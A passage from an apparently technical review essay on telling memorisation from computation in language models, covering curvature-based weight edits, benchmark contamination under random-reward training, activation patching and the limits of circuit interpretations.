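The ranking ignores the size of Cᵢⱼ. By the same second-order approximation, deleting a component raises the loss by about ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ², so the edit can delete a large component that matters to the loss and keep one that is almost zero. A reproduction project, *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, plans to compare the original ranking with one that includes Cᵢⱼ² on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2. So far it lists only the original paper's figures, as expected results.

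### How much recitation the edit removes

Merullo and colleagues collected passages that OLMo-2 7B could continue word for word, giving it 64 tokens and asking for the next 48. They used half of the passages to choose settings for the edit and half to test it. In a second test, the model had to supply the last eight tokens of 512 famous quotations, which had not been used to choose the settings.

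The table compares the curvature edit with two others. Balanced Subnet trains a mask over the weights to forget a given list of passages. The singular-value edit drops the smallest components of the weight matrices and ranks them without data. Perplexity is exp(average of −ln p) over the tokens of a text, so a perplexity of 19 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens.

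| Edit | Training passages repeated exactly (%) | Quotations finished exactly (%) | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.0 |
| Curvature | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.8 |
| Singular values | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.6 |

The curvature edit carried over to the quotations far better than Balanced Subnet did, so it removed something that memorised texts have in common. But the singular-value edit did almost as well in this model. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter version, where 27.7% of the quotations survived it, compared with 39.6% for the singular-value edit.

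The edit damaged some memories without removing them. Given the opening words about Mr and Mrs Dursley of number four, the edited model still wrote "Privet Drive", then added "London" and continued the sentence. It also continued the preamble of the US constitution correctly. Shifting the position at which a prompt began raised the average length of exact recitation from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. The researchers do not claim to have erased the memories, and expect that further training could bring them back.

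An experiment on images gives a clearer test because the researchers chose what the network would have to memorise. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after giving 10% of the training images random labels. The network could learn those labels only by memorising them. After the edit, the share of these images to which it gave the false label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share to which it gave the true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Its accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Evidently, the network had learned enough to classify most of the mislabelled images correctly, but the memorised labels had been overriding what it had learned.

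### Which abilities survive

Merullo and colleagues then gave the edited OLMo-2 7B a range of ordinary tests. They report that it kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning, 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source text, 74% to 86% on questions about facts without a source, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. These are some of the individual results:

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Share kept (%) |
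|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106 |
| Formal fallacies | 54.0 | 52.0 | 96 |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95 |
| TriviaQA from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83 |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74 |
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40 |

The two TriviaQA rows are the most informative comparison because they use the same kind of question and differ only in the source text. The model could still find answers in a text it was given, but it could no longer recall some of the facts it had memorised. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It hardly changed for naming a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value for naming a company's chief executive.

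How the other tests rank depends on how the loss is measured. As a share of the original score, the model lost more on GSM8K than on PopQA, but in log-odds it lost slightly more on PopQA (1.03 against 0.94). Measuring loss as a share of the original score can also make an ability look robust when the model had little of it to begin with. The model kept 96% of its score on formal fallacies, where it has to say whether an argument is valid, but a score of 54% is barely better than guessing.

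The edited model answered 12 more of the 250 Boolean expression questions correctly than the unedited model, but in the example that Merullo and colleagues print to illustrate this gain, it got the right answer despite two logical mistakes. The task was to evaluate "False or not (True) and False". The unedited model answered True, which is wrong, and the edited model correctly answered False. However, the edited model grouped the terms in the wrong order and evaluated "False or not (True)" as True.

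General harm to the model doesn't explain the damage to arithmetic, because Balanced Subnet raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did but left accuracy at 61.0% on GSM8K and 27.2% on multi-step arithmetic. The curvature edit also left accuracy on the computer science questions in MMLU-Pro almost unchanged (26.1% before and 26.3% after), while accuracy on the maths questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%.

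In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original, found 80 and 160 correctly, and then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that models solve word problems by first representing the operation and then carrying it out. If they do, the edit seems to have damaged mainly the second stage.

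### Narrowly used weights need not store answers

The model may not have memorised its sums. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from the company where Merullo and colleagues work, suggests that a learned rule for a sum such as 30 + 60 uses parts of the model that memorised text also uses, and compares this to people's reliance on multiplication tables. timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) less cautiously summed up the result as showing that maths requires a lot of memorisation.

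The argument for memorisation runs as follows:

1. The edit deletes components with low average curvature.
2. Reciting memorised text depends on those components.
3. Arithmetic depends on them too.
4. Therefore the model does arithmetic by recalling stored answers.

The first three steps are well supported, but the fourth doesn't follow. A component has low average curvature if few tokens in the sample depend on it, whatever its function. Suppose one token in 1,000 requires an addition, and a perfect adding mechanism has a curvature of 50 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 0.05, far below that of the grammar direction in the earlier example, so the edit would delete it.

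K-FAC exaggerates this effect because it treats the two factors in the curvature as independent. They are not independent for an adder whose input and gradient directions are both active only on sums. If both squared factors equal 1 on one token in 1,000 and 0 on the rest, the average of their product is 0.001, but K-FAC multiplies the two averages and gets 0.000001. A rarely used mechanism can therefore rank at the bottom even if it matters a great deal on the tokens that use it.

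*CrispEdit* (2026) also relies on the fact that most inputs don't depend on low-curvature directions. It confines new edits to these directions to disturb a model's other abilities as little as possible. The method doesn't require the directions to contain memories.

At least one narrow mechanism is known to compute. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, including Merullo, found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, that add numbers (*Arithmetic in the Wild*, 2026). The model uses the same 28 for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February in later layers.

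The researchers confirmed this by patching. When they moved the relevant part of the activation from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". They also patched in the other direction, from months questions the model had answered wrongly into plain sums, and the model gave the correct total in 63% of these interventions. A table of questions and answers would not produce an intermediate sum that works in another task.

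Feucht and colleagues' result shows that a model can do arithmetic with very few neurons without storing the answers. It doesn't show that the edit affected an adder of this kind, because they studied Llama-3.1-8B rather than OLMo-2 and did not measure curvature. The partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found fall between stored answers and an adder, since each rule is narrow and the answer comes from their sum.

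The pattern of errors could help decide between these explanations. In the sheep problem, the edited model got the hundreds and units right but the tens wrong. *The Shape of Addition* explains many ordinary off-by-one errors as carries that fall on the wrong side of a threshold because the model represents them imprecisely. Damaging a calculation should often produce such near misses, but there is no obvious reason why deleting a table entry would. One example proves little, but the edited model's other wrong sums would be easy to classify.

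Two further tests would be more decisive. One is to compare common sums with rare ones of the same size. If the model stores sums one by one, the removal should damage performance more on the rare ones, as it did with rare facts. The other is to recompute the curvature on text full of arithmetic. A mechanism used for all sums should then rise towards the top of the ranking, but separately stored sums should stay near the bottom, because each would still be active on only a few tokens.

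### Exact curvature in smaller networks

The choice of data changes the ranking. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) independently tested the idea in networks small enough that they could compute each layer's curvature matrix exactly. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, plus 500 images of random noise with random labels.

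Keeping about 45 of the highest-curvature directions in the first layer gave nearly full accuracy on the photographs but less than 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as the researchers kept more directions, so no cut-off separated them, and editing only that layer would have revealed no sign of memorisation.

For a second classifier, the researchers gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. When they edited all layers together, the high-curvature directions favoured the true labels only if the curvature had been computed from correctly labelled photographs alone. Merullo and colleagues did not need to exclude mislabelled data in this way for their networks, but the result shows that a component's rank depends partly on the data used to compute the curvature.

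Bernstein and colleagues also worked out a simple case on paper. A linear model learns from n examples with r informative features and d random ones, which they call a barcode because they can identify individual examples. Some labels are wrong, and with few examples the model uses the barcode to fit those errors. Deleting the barcode's weights after training lowers the expected squared error on new, correctly labelled examples by

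σ² × d / (n − r − d − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the label errors. With n = 100, r = 10 and d = 39, the error falls by 0.78σ².

This formula assumes that the barcode can be distinguished from the informative features. If an informative feature is weak, its direction mixes with the barcode's, and deleting low-curvature directions removes both. In that case, deleting nothing is best when few labels are wrong. A rarely used skill in a language model may likewise be mixed with memorised material and removed along with it.

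In one experiment, removal did uncover a hidden ability. Bernstein and colleagues trained a small transformer to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. The model first learned to do this for new rules, then got worse at them as it memorised the rules in its training data. Deleting low-curvature directions from a feed-forward block recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules. The same edit to an attention block only made the model worse.

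### A model that improves under meaningless rewards

While Merullo and colleagues looked for memorised text in general, Yan and colleagues studied a case in which memorisation may have distorted a test of ability. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, scored much higher on standard tests after reinforcement learning, even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. Such rewards can't teach mathematics, so other researchers suspected contamination, and Yan and colleagues set out to find the mechanism.

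The paper's best evidence of contamination comes from showing models only the first part of a test question. Qwen2.5-Math could often supply the rest of the question and the answer for two tests, MATH-500 and MinervaMath. The rest of a question can't be calculated from its first part, so the model must have seen many of these questions before. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2 7B could not do this. Training also did not visibly improve completion on LiveMathBench, a newer test that serves as the uncontaminated comparison.

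Yan and colleagues also tracked perplexity during training with rewards for incorrect answers. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answer fell while that of the full text, which includes the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. They interpret the divergence as a sign that the model formed a shortcut from the question to a stored answer and became worse at modelling ordinary text as a result.

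The answers' perplexity stayed high on LiveMathBench, which is evidence against a general improvement in how the model formats its answers. But LiveMathBench is also much harder for the model, and a model that can't solve a problem should assign a low probability to the correct answer. New problems as easy as those in MATH-500 would make a fairer comparison.

Meaningless rewards can also raise scores when the model has no stored answers to recall. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of OLMo-2 7B from different stages of its development on newly generated school-style arithmetic problems. One copy, taken early in the second stage of training, started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs with random rewards. Most of this gain came from four runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The average change varied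 widely across the twelve copies from that stage, from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points in only three.

In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, training with random rewards raised a model's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The training may therefore have strengthened a way of responding that the model already had. They accept that this could be as shallow as a more reliable way of producing answers.

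Contamination therefore can't fully explain the gains under meaningless rewards, although it may explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. Yan and colleagues attribute a small gain on LiveMathBench to better formatting and latent abilities. These could also have contributed to the MATH-500 gain, so the size of that gain doesn't show how many answers the model recalled.

### Putting the old weights back

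To locate the shortcut, Yan and colleagues patched activations from the trained model into the base model. Patching feed-forward blocks restored far more accuracy than patching attention. Recovery was also high in the early layers and fell suddenly at layer 21. From these results and other measures that peaked between layers 18 and 20, they proposed that those three layers trigger the recall and that layers 21 and 22 adapt the signal for the rest of the network.

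They tested the proposal by giving some feed-forward blocks of the trained model their old weights back. The test used questions that the base model had got wrong and the trained model got right, which Yan and colleagues call leaked. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 78 | 50 |
| Trained model | 98 | 88 |
| Trained model, layers 18–20 reset | 86 | 72 |
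| Trained model, layers 21–22 reset | 92 | 78 |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 on MinervaMath. On LiveMathBench, accuracy on the questions selected in the same way stayed at 70% under every reset. The reset layers matter more for the gains on contaminated tests, but they are not enough to produce those gains on their own. When only layers 18 to 22 kept their new weights, accuracy on MinervaMath was 46%, below the base model's 50%.

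The first row of the table shows a problem with how the questions were selected. If the base model had got them all wrong, it should score 0%, but it scores 78% on MATH-500. Presumably its answers vary from one attempt to the next or with how the researchers ask. Suppose both models solve a certain kind of question 70% of the time. With one attempt each, the base model fails and the trained model succeeds on 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, of those questions. These would be selected even though training changed nothing, and the base model would solve about 70% of them on a second attempt.

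Many of the "leaked" questions may therefore be ones that the base model could usually answer, by whatever means. The model could also go from a wrong answer to a right one because it has learned to solve the question, or because it has stopped formatting its answer badly. The completion test would be a better way to select questions, because it can show that the model has seen a particular one.

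The tests may also have been small. All the percentages above are even, as they would be with 50 questions per test, and the fall from 98% to 86% would then be only six questions. The LiveMathBench result is also less clear than the constant 70% suggests, because the questions that the model got right both before and after training were the ones more sensitive to the resets. Yan and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two groups of questions, but the reset may also disturb ordinary problem-solving.

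The pattern partly recurs in related models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, resetting layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy on 38 selected questions from 39.5% to 2.6%. In Qwen3-8B, which also completes test questions from memory, patching showed no comparable peak in the middle layers. No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment.

### Memorised answers can be amplified

Yan and colleagues also scaled individual neurons while the trained model ran. In each layer they chose the ten neurons with the highest score

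sᵢ = |nᵢ| × (1 + λ × overlap)

where nᵢ is the neuron's activation, λ is a constant, and "overlap" is the share of the correct answer's tokens that appear among the ten tokens the neuron promotes most. On the contaminated tests, amplifying the chosen neurons in layer 18 raised accuracy by 4.4 points, and suppressing them lowered it by 3.8. On the clean test, scaling had no consistent effect.

If the affected answers were memorised, a response to amplification is not evidence of genuine ability. The result is also evidence against the idea that recall is always saturated, although accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong.

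They chose the neurons using a score that depends on the correct answer, so amplifying them may push the model towards that answer even if the neurons have nothing to do with memory. This weakens the evidence, and Akhtar's film-review experiment had the same flaw. The lack of a consistent effect on clean questions is somewhat reassuring, since a direct push towards the right answer should have helped there too.

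A grid of results for all 28 layers and several scaling factors is much noisier. Its accuracies are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 questions per cell and a standard error of about 8 points. Scaling neurons in some of the earliest layers gave 55% accuracy, as high as one would expect from the supposed trigger.

One example from the study is more persuasive than the averages. The problem is to find an infinite sum of fractions made from Fibonacci numbers, which equals 2. Yan and colleagues report that the model failed without amplification and answered 2 when they tripled the neurons' activations. The amplified model wrote out partial sums that rose past 2 to 2.519, then concluded that they approach 2. A sum of positive terms can't converge to 2 once it has passed 2, so the answer did not come from the written steps. Recall is a plausible source, but amplifying neurons chosen for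 promoting the token "2" would produce the same result.

### An audit of suspicious answers

Suppressing the supposed circuit on every question would be a poor test for contamination, because it could also harm answers that don't rely on leaked material. Yan and colleagues therefore use a probe on layer 19 to score each question for signs of leakage, and intervene only if the score is above that of 99% of control questions. The intervention halves the activations of the 50 neurons in that layer that the probe ranks highest. If a correct answer becomes incorrect, they count the original answer as dependent on the shortcut.

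| Test | Gate fired | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, wrong before training and right after | 79 of 128 | 100.0 | 85.2 |
| AIME-2025 | 0 of 30 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| OlymMATH (easy) | 0 of 100 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| OmniMATH | 3 of 100 | 36.0 | 35.0 |

The LiveMathBench score here covers all 100 questions in the sample, so it isn't comparable with the 70% in the reset experiment.

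The gate is selective, which is useful in an audit. But the unchanged scores on AIME-2025 and LiveMathBench are not evidence that suppression leaves real problem-solving intact, because suppression never ran on those questions. The probe might also be responding to the style of MATH-500 rather than to contamination. Testing it on new problems written in the same style would distinguish these explanations.

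The intervention removed 19 of the 128 correct answers. Yan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0000038, which is the probability that 19 fair coins all land the same way. But every selected answer was correct to begin with, so almost any disturbance strong enough to change answers would pass this test. Suppressing 50 other neurons in the same layer would show how many answers an arbitrary disturbance removes.

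The other 109 answers survived. In 49 cases the gate never fired, and in 60 it fired but the answer stayed correct. Some of those 60 may be real solutions. Others may be memories that the model also stores elsewhere, or that survive when 50 neurons are halved. The reset experiment makes memorisation a serious possibility, because the base model could already answer most of the MATH-500 questions selected for that experiment before the training that supposedly built the shortcut. The audit can therefore give reason to suspect that a lost answer was memorised, but it can't rule out memorisation when an answer survives. Forcing the gate open on correct answers to newly written problems would at least show how often the audit wrongly flags a real solution.

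## What each kind of intervention can and cannot tell apart

Removing a component can show that an answer depends on it, but not what the component computes. To tell a stored answer from a computed one, a researcher needs an intervention that would affect each differently. Replacing an intermediate step of the supposed computation comes closest.

### Swapping an intermediate step

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". It could do this by working out the state and then recalling its capital, or by using a stored direct link from the whole prompt to "Austin".

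The researchers looked for the intermediate step by training 30 million features to stand in for the model's feed-forward neurons, which are harder to interpret. They traced how the features influenced one another on this prompt and grouped those with related meanings. One group represented Texas, and another promoted the names of capitals.

They then tested these groups in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made it answer with something that wasn't a capital. Finally, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

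A stored link from the question to "Austin" would not produce this result, since the prompt still mentions Dallas and doesn't mention California. General damage to the model is also unlikely to explain it, because the damage would have to produce the one state capital out of fifty that the two-step account predicts. The swap works like a perturbation test, except that the researcher changes a detail inside the model instead of in the prompt.

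A similar experiment on poetry shows that the place of the intervention matters. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green", trying this at each token position. The intervention changed the probability of the last word only when applied at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. If it had simply made the word "green" more likely, it should have worked at least as well just before the end of the line.

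The swap doesn't show how much of the original answer came from the two-step route, which Lindsey and colleagues say exists alongside a shortcut. Suppose the two-step route adds 1 to the logit of "Austin" and the shortcut, a memorized link, adds 4. Moving the two-step contribution to "Sacramento" at its normal strength leaves "Austin" ahead by 4 to 1. At five times that strength, "Sacramento" wins by 5 to 4, even though most of the original answer came from the shortcut. The researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original values, which goes further than removing them. Some of their other swaps had to be stronger than this one to work.

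Setting the Texas features to zero, without adding anything, would help separate the routes. If the model no longer answered "Austin", the original answer depended on the intermediate step. If it still answered "Austin", but the swap still produced "Sacramento", the model could probably use either route.

Each of the two steps is recall, because a fact such as Dallas being in Texas can't be calculated. The experiment is therefore evidence that the model combines two stored facts, but a model that combines some pairs may fail on many others. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of two-step questions and 18% of three-step questions without written reasoning. These figures rose to 60% and 34% when the input also contained the numbers from 1 to 300. The numbers are irrelevant to the questions, so the model presumably used the extra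 positions for computation.

The Dallas prompt is also one of the successes that Lindsey and colleagues chose to present. They estimate that their tracing method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A researcher could adapt the swap to the Socrates prompt by adding a second rule: "If all philosophers are thinkers and all carpenters are dancers, and Socrates is a philosopher, then Socrates is a". If the model applies the rules, replacing its representation of Socrates as a philosopher with one of Socrates as a carpenter should change the answer from "thinker" to "dancer". If it instead copies a familiar ending, the answer should stay the same or change to something unrelated.

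### Several circuits can explain one behaviour

When an intervention has the predicted effect, a different account of the network may predict it too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such accounts in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

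There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". They give the same output from different intermediate values:

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

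The researchers ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logical operation. Across the 85 circuits, they found 45,543 readings that fitted all of a circuit's activations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

A single neuron can have several interpretations because its activation can take many values, and the researcher has to decide which of them count as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 on the four rows of the table. With a cut-off of 0.3 the neuron computes "A or B", and with a cut-off of 0.8 it computes "A and B".

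Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that matched their intermediate values. Neurons counted as a match only if replacing their activations changed the model's output exactly as replacing the values would change the algorithm's output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Interventions therefore don't guarantee a unique explanation either.

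As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but adding operations beyond four did not reduce it further. Preferring the simplest reading still left more than one.

If researchers only want to change a model's output, an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it lets them predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Uniqueness matters when researchers want to know whether an answer came from memory, because without it they would have to accept both "the model recalled it" and "the model worked it out".

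XOR is an unusually hard case, though. It has only four possible inputs, so no new input can distinguish a memorised table from a calculation. Most questions put to a language model have endless variants to test. A researcher also doesn't need to eliminate every rival circuit to decide between recall and computation. Many of the rival circuits may include a representation of Texas on the way to "Austin" and differ only in which neurons they use.

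### Patching can open an unused pathway

Researchers often patch only one direction within an activation, because a whole head or layer carries information about many things. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can have the intended effect through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden neurons:

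h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only the third neuron carries the signal from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the second is always 0, although changing it would affect the output.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 2 and patches in activations from a run on 10. The hidden states are (2, 0, 2) and (10, 0, 10).

| What the researcher patches | Hidden state | Output |
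|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |
| First neuron | (10, 0, 2) | 2 |
| Second neuron | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |
| Third neuron | (2, 0, 10) | 10 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (6, 4, 2) | 10 |

The direction in the last row combines the first two neurons. The runs differ by 8/√2 along it, so the patch adds (4, 4, 0) to the hidden state. This difference comes from the first neuron, but the patch spreads it over both neurons, and the change to the second neuron affects the output. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the direction carries the signal, as the third neuron does.

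Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In one prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and the model predicts "Mary" after "John gave a bottle of milk to". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name to later heads, which copy the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing.

The researchers trained a direction in that block's neuron activations so that patching along it, from a prompt with the two names in the opposite order, would make the model favour the wrong name. This lowered the logit difference between the names by 46.7% on average, whereas patching the whole block raised it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero, the reduction was only 13.5%. That part had no effect alone, so most of the reduction came from combining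 the two parts, as in the small network.

This illusion is possible in many layers. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activations cannot affect its output. Directions in the residual stream seem less vulnerable. Patching a direction trained at the same depth lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average, and patching the whole stream lowered it by 123.6%.

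Another possible interpretation of the illusion is that the block contains two real signals that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because such pairs would have to exist in nearly every feed-forward block between two communicating components. In the three-neuron network the distinction is partly artificial, since a change of coordinates can exchange the "real" and "illusory" directions. That is harder to argue for GPT-2, where the coordinates would have to mix separate components. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the direction is still useful for predicting and controlling the model. They are right, but this usefulness doesn't show how the model originally chose "Mary".

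The same problem affects weight edits. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the layer's weights. An edit can therefore make a model state a new fact by activating an otherwise unused pathway, even if those weights never stored the old fact. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could successfully edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

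### A flexible enough mapping can match anything

To claim that a network carries out an algorithm, a researcher needs a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. For the Dallas prompt, the mapping has to specify which activations represent "Texas". *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if there is no limit on how complicated this mapping can be.

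They proved that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that every layer still distinguishes all possible inputs and that each layer has some state that would produce any desired output. The mapping can then identify the input from the activations, work out what the algorithm would do after an intervention, and select a state that gives this answer, so the mapping itself performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

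Suppose a network gives each question an arbitrary number and looks up the answer in a table. The question about Dallas is 17, which is stored with "Austin", and the one about Oakland is 31, which is stored with "Sacramento". A researcher who believes that the network first finds the state could label 17 and the numbers for other Texan cities "Texas", and label 31 "California". To change the state from Texas to California, the researcher then changes 17 to 31, and the network answers "Sacramento". It does this without representing states at all, because the grouping of cities by state exists only in the researcher's labels.

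Sutter and colleagues tested this on prompts like the one about Mary and John, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. They trained flexible, non-linear mappings to match the models to an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. On examples the mappings hadn't seen, swapping this variable produced the predicted answer every time, even in untrained models with random weights. The swap also worked, though less accurately, in the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

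The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a mapping from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In the experiments, though, the mappings did work on new examples of the same kind, which weakens this defence. Using only linear mappings avoids the problem, and the scaling, steering and patching experiments on language models mostly do this already. But networks may represent some things non-linearly, and a linear method would miss them. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the mappings should be.

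A good safeguard for step-swapping is to test the swapped representation in a different context from the one it came from. A researcher could take "California" from a sentence about its beaches and insert it into a question about the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the answer changes to "Los Angeles", the representation behaves like a state rather than a label for the Oakland question. Lindsey and colleagues had some protection of this kind because, before testing their features' effects, they named the features based on the varied texts that activate them.

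Another safeguard is to apply the whole method to an untrained network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the field to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotional situations, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. Several interpretability methods, including causal ones, also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

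### Circuits that recur in every task

One sign of a common mechanism is that the same components produce the answers to a question and to its variants. The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

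For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers used two fast approximations of patching, EAP-IG and RelP, to select the 10% of components with the greatest estimated effect on the answer. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples. The researchers then ablated each task's circuit and compared the loss of accuracy on that task with the average loss from ablating the other five circuits.

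| Components | Method | Median share of an example's selected components in the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The same heads and blocks recurred across examples, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Ablating a task's own neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's, although few neurons recurred across examples. In a smaller test on Gemma-2-2B, sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like neurons.

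Suppose the circuit for the Socrates prompt shares 85% of its heads and blocks with the circuit for a version with invented names. This overlap is weak evidence of inference if the Socrates circuit also shares 80% with the circuit for a sum. Low overlap between neurons isn't good evidence of a different mechanism, because the neurons involved also vary between ordinary examples of one task. Researchers have to compare the overlap between a question and its variants with the overlap among the variants and the overlap with unrelated tasks.

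The choice of method can affect which circuit is found more than the choice of task does. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared 23% of their combined heads and blocks, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56% on average.

Li and Subramani also consider a more favourable interpretation, in which reusing general operations, such as retrieving something from the prompt, helps models generalise. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 feed-forward blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the start of the text, but the other two attended to relevant words in every task. Such reuse could well be part of a real ability. But the same heads would presumably also help a model retrieve a memorised answer, so their presence doesn't distinguish real ability from memorisation.

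Addition was a partial exception. When the researchers ablated only the components of the addition circuit that another task's circuit lacked, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Some mechanisms therefore seem to be separate even at the level of heads and blocks.

### Activations outside their normal range

In the three-neuron example, patching along the misleading direction produced the hidden state (6, 4, 2). No input produces this state, because for every input the second neuron is 0 and the other two are equal. Strong interventions on language models can also create states that never occur in ordinary use, and training has not shaped how the model responds to them.

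Suppose a neuron's activation is max(0, s − 10), where s measures how well the residual stream matches the neuron's reading vector. On ordinary text, s stays between 0 and 4, so the activation is zero. If a steering vector raises s by 12, the activation rises to between 2 and 6. The neuron may then change the answer, even though it never does so on ordinary text. Akhtar's twelvefold multiplication and COMPASS's steering of heads by nearly 16 standard deviations both carry this risk.

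Suppression can have the same problem. If a neuron's activation is usually between 3 and 5, zero is an abnormal value, which may itself cause some of the damage from ablation. Li and Subramani therefore repeated their experiments with average activations instead of zeros, and their conclusions held.

An effect at extreme intervention strength can still show that the weights support some behaviour. To learn whether the model ordinarily uses the pathway involved, researchers can start with a small intervention and track the logit difference as they strengthen it, comparing the intervention's size with the activation's natural variation. The model more plausibly uses the pathway already if the effect begins well within the normal range, whereas an effect that appears only far outside that range may come from a new pathway that the intervention opened.

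### The five interventions compared
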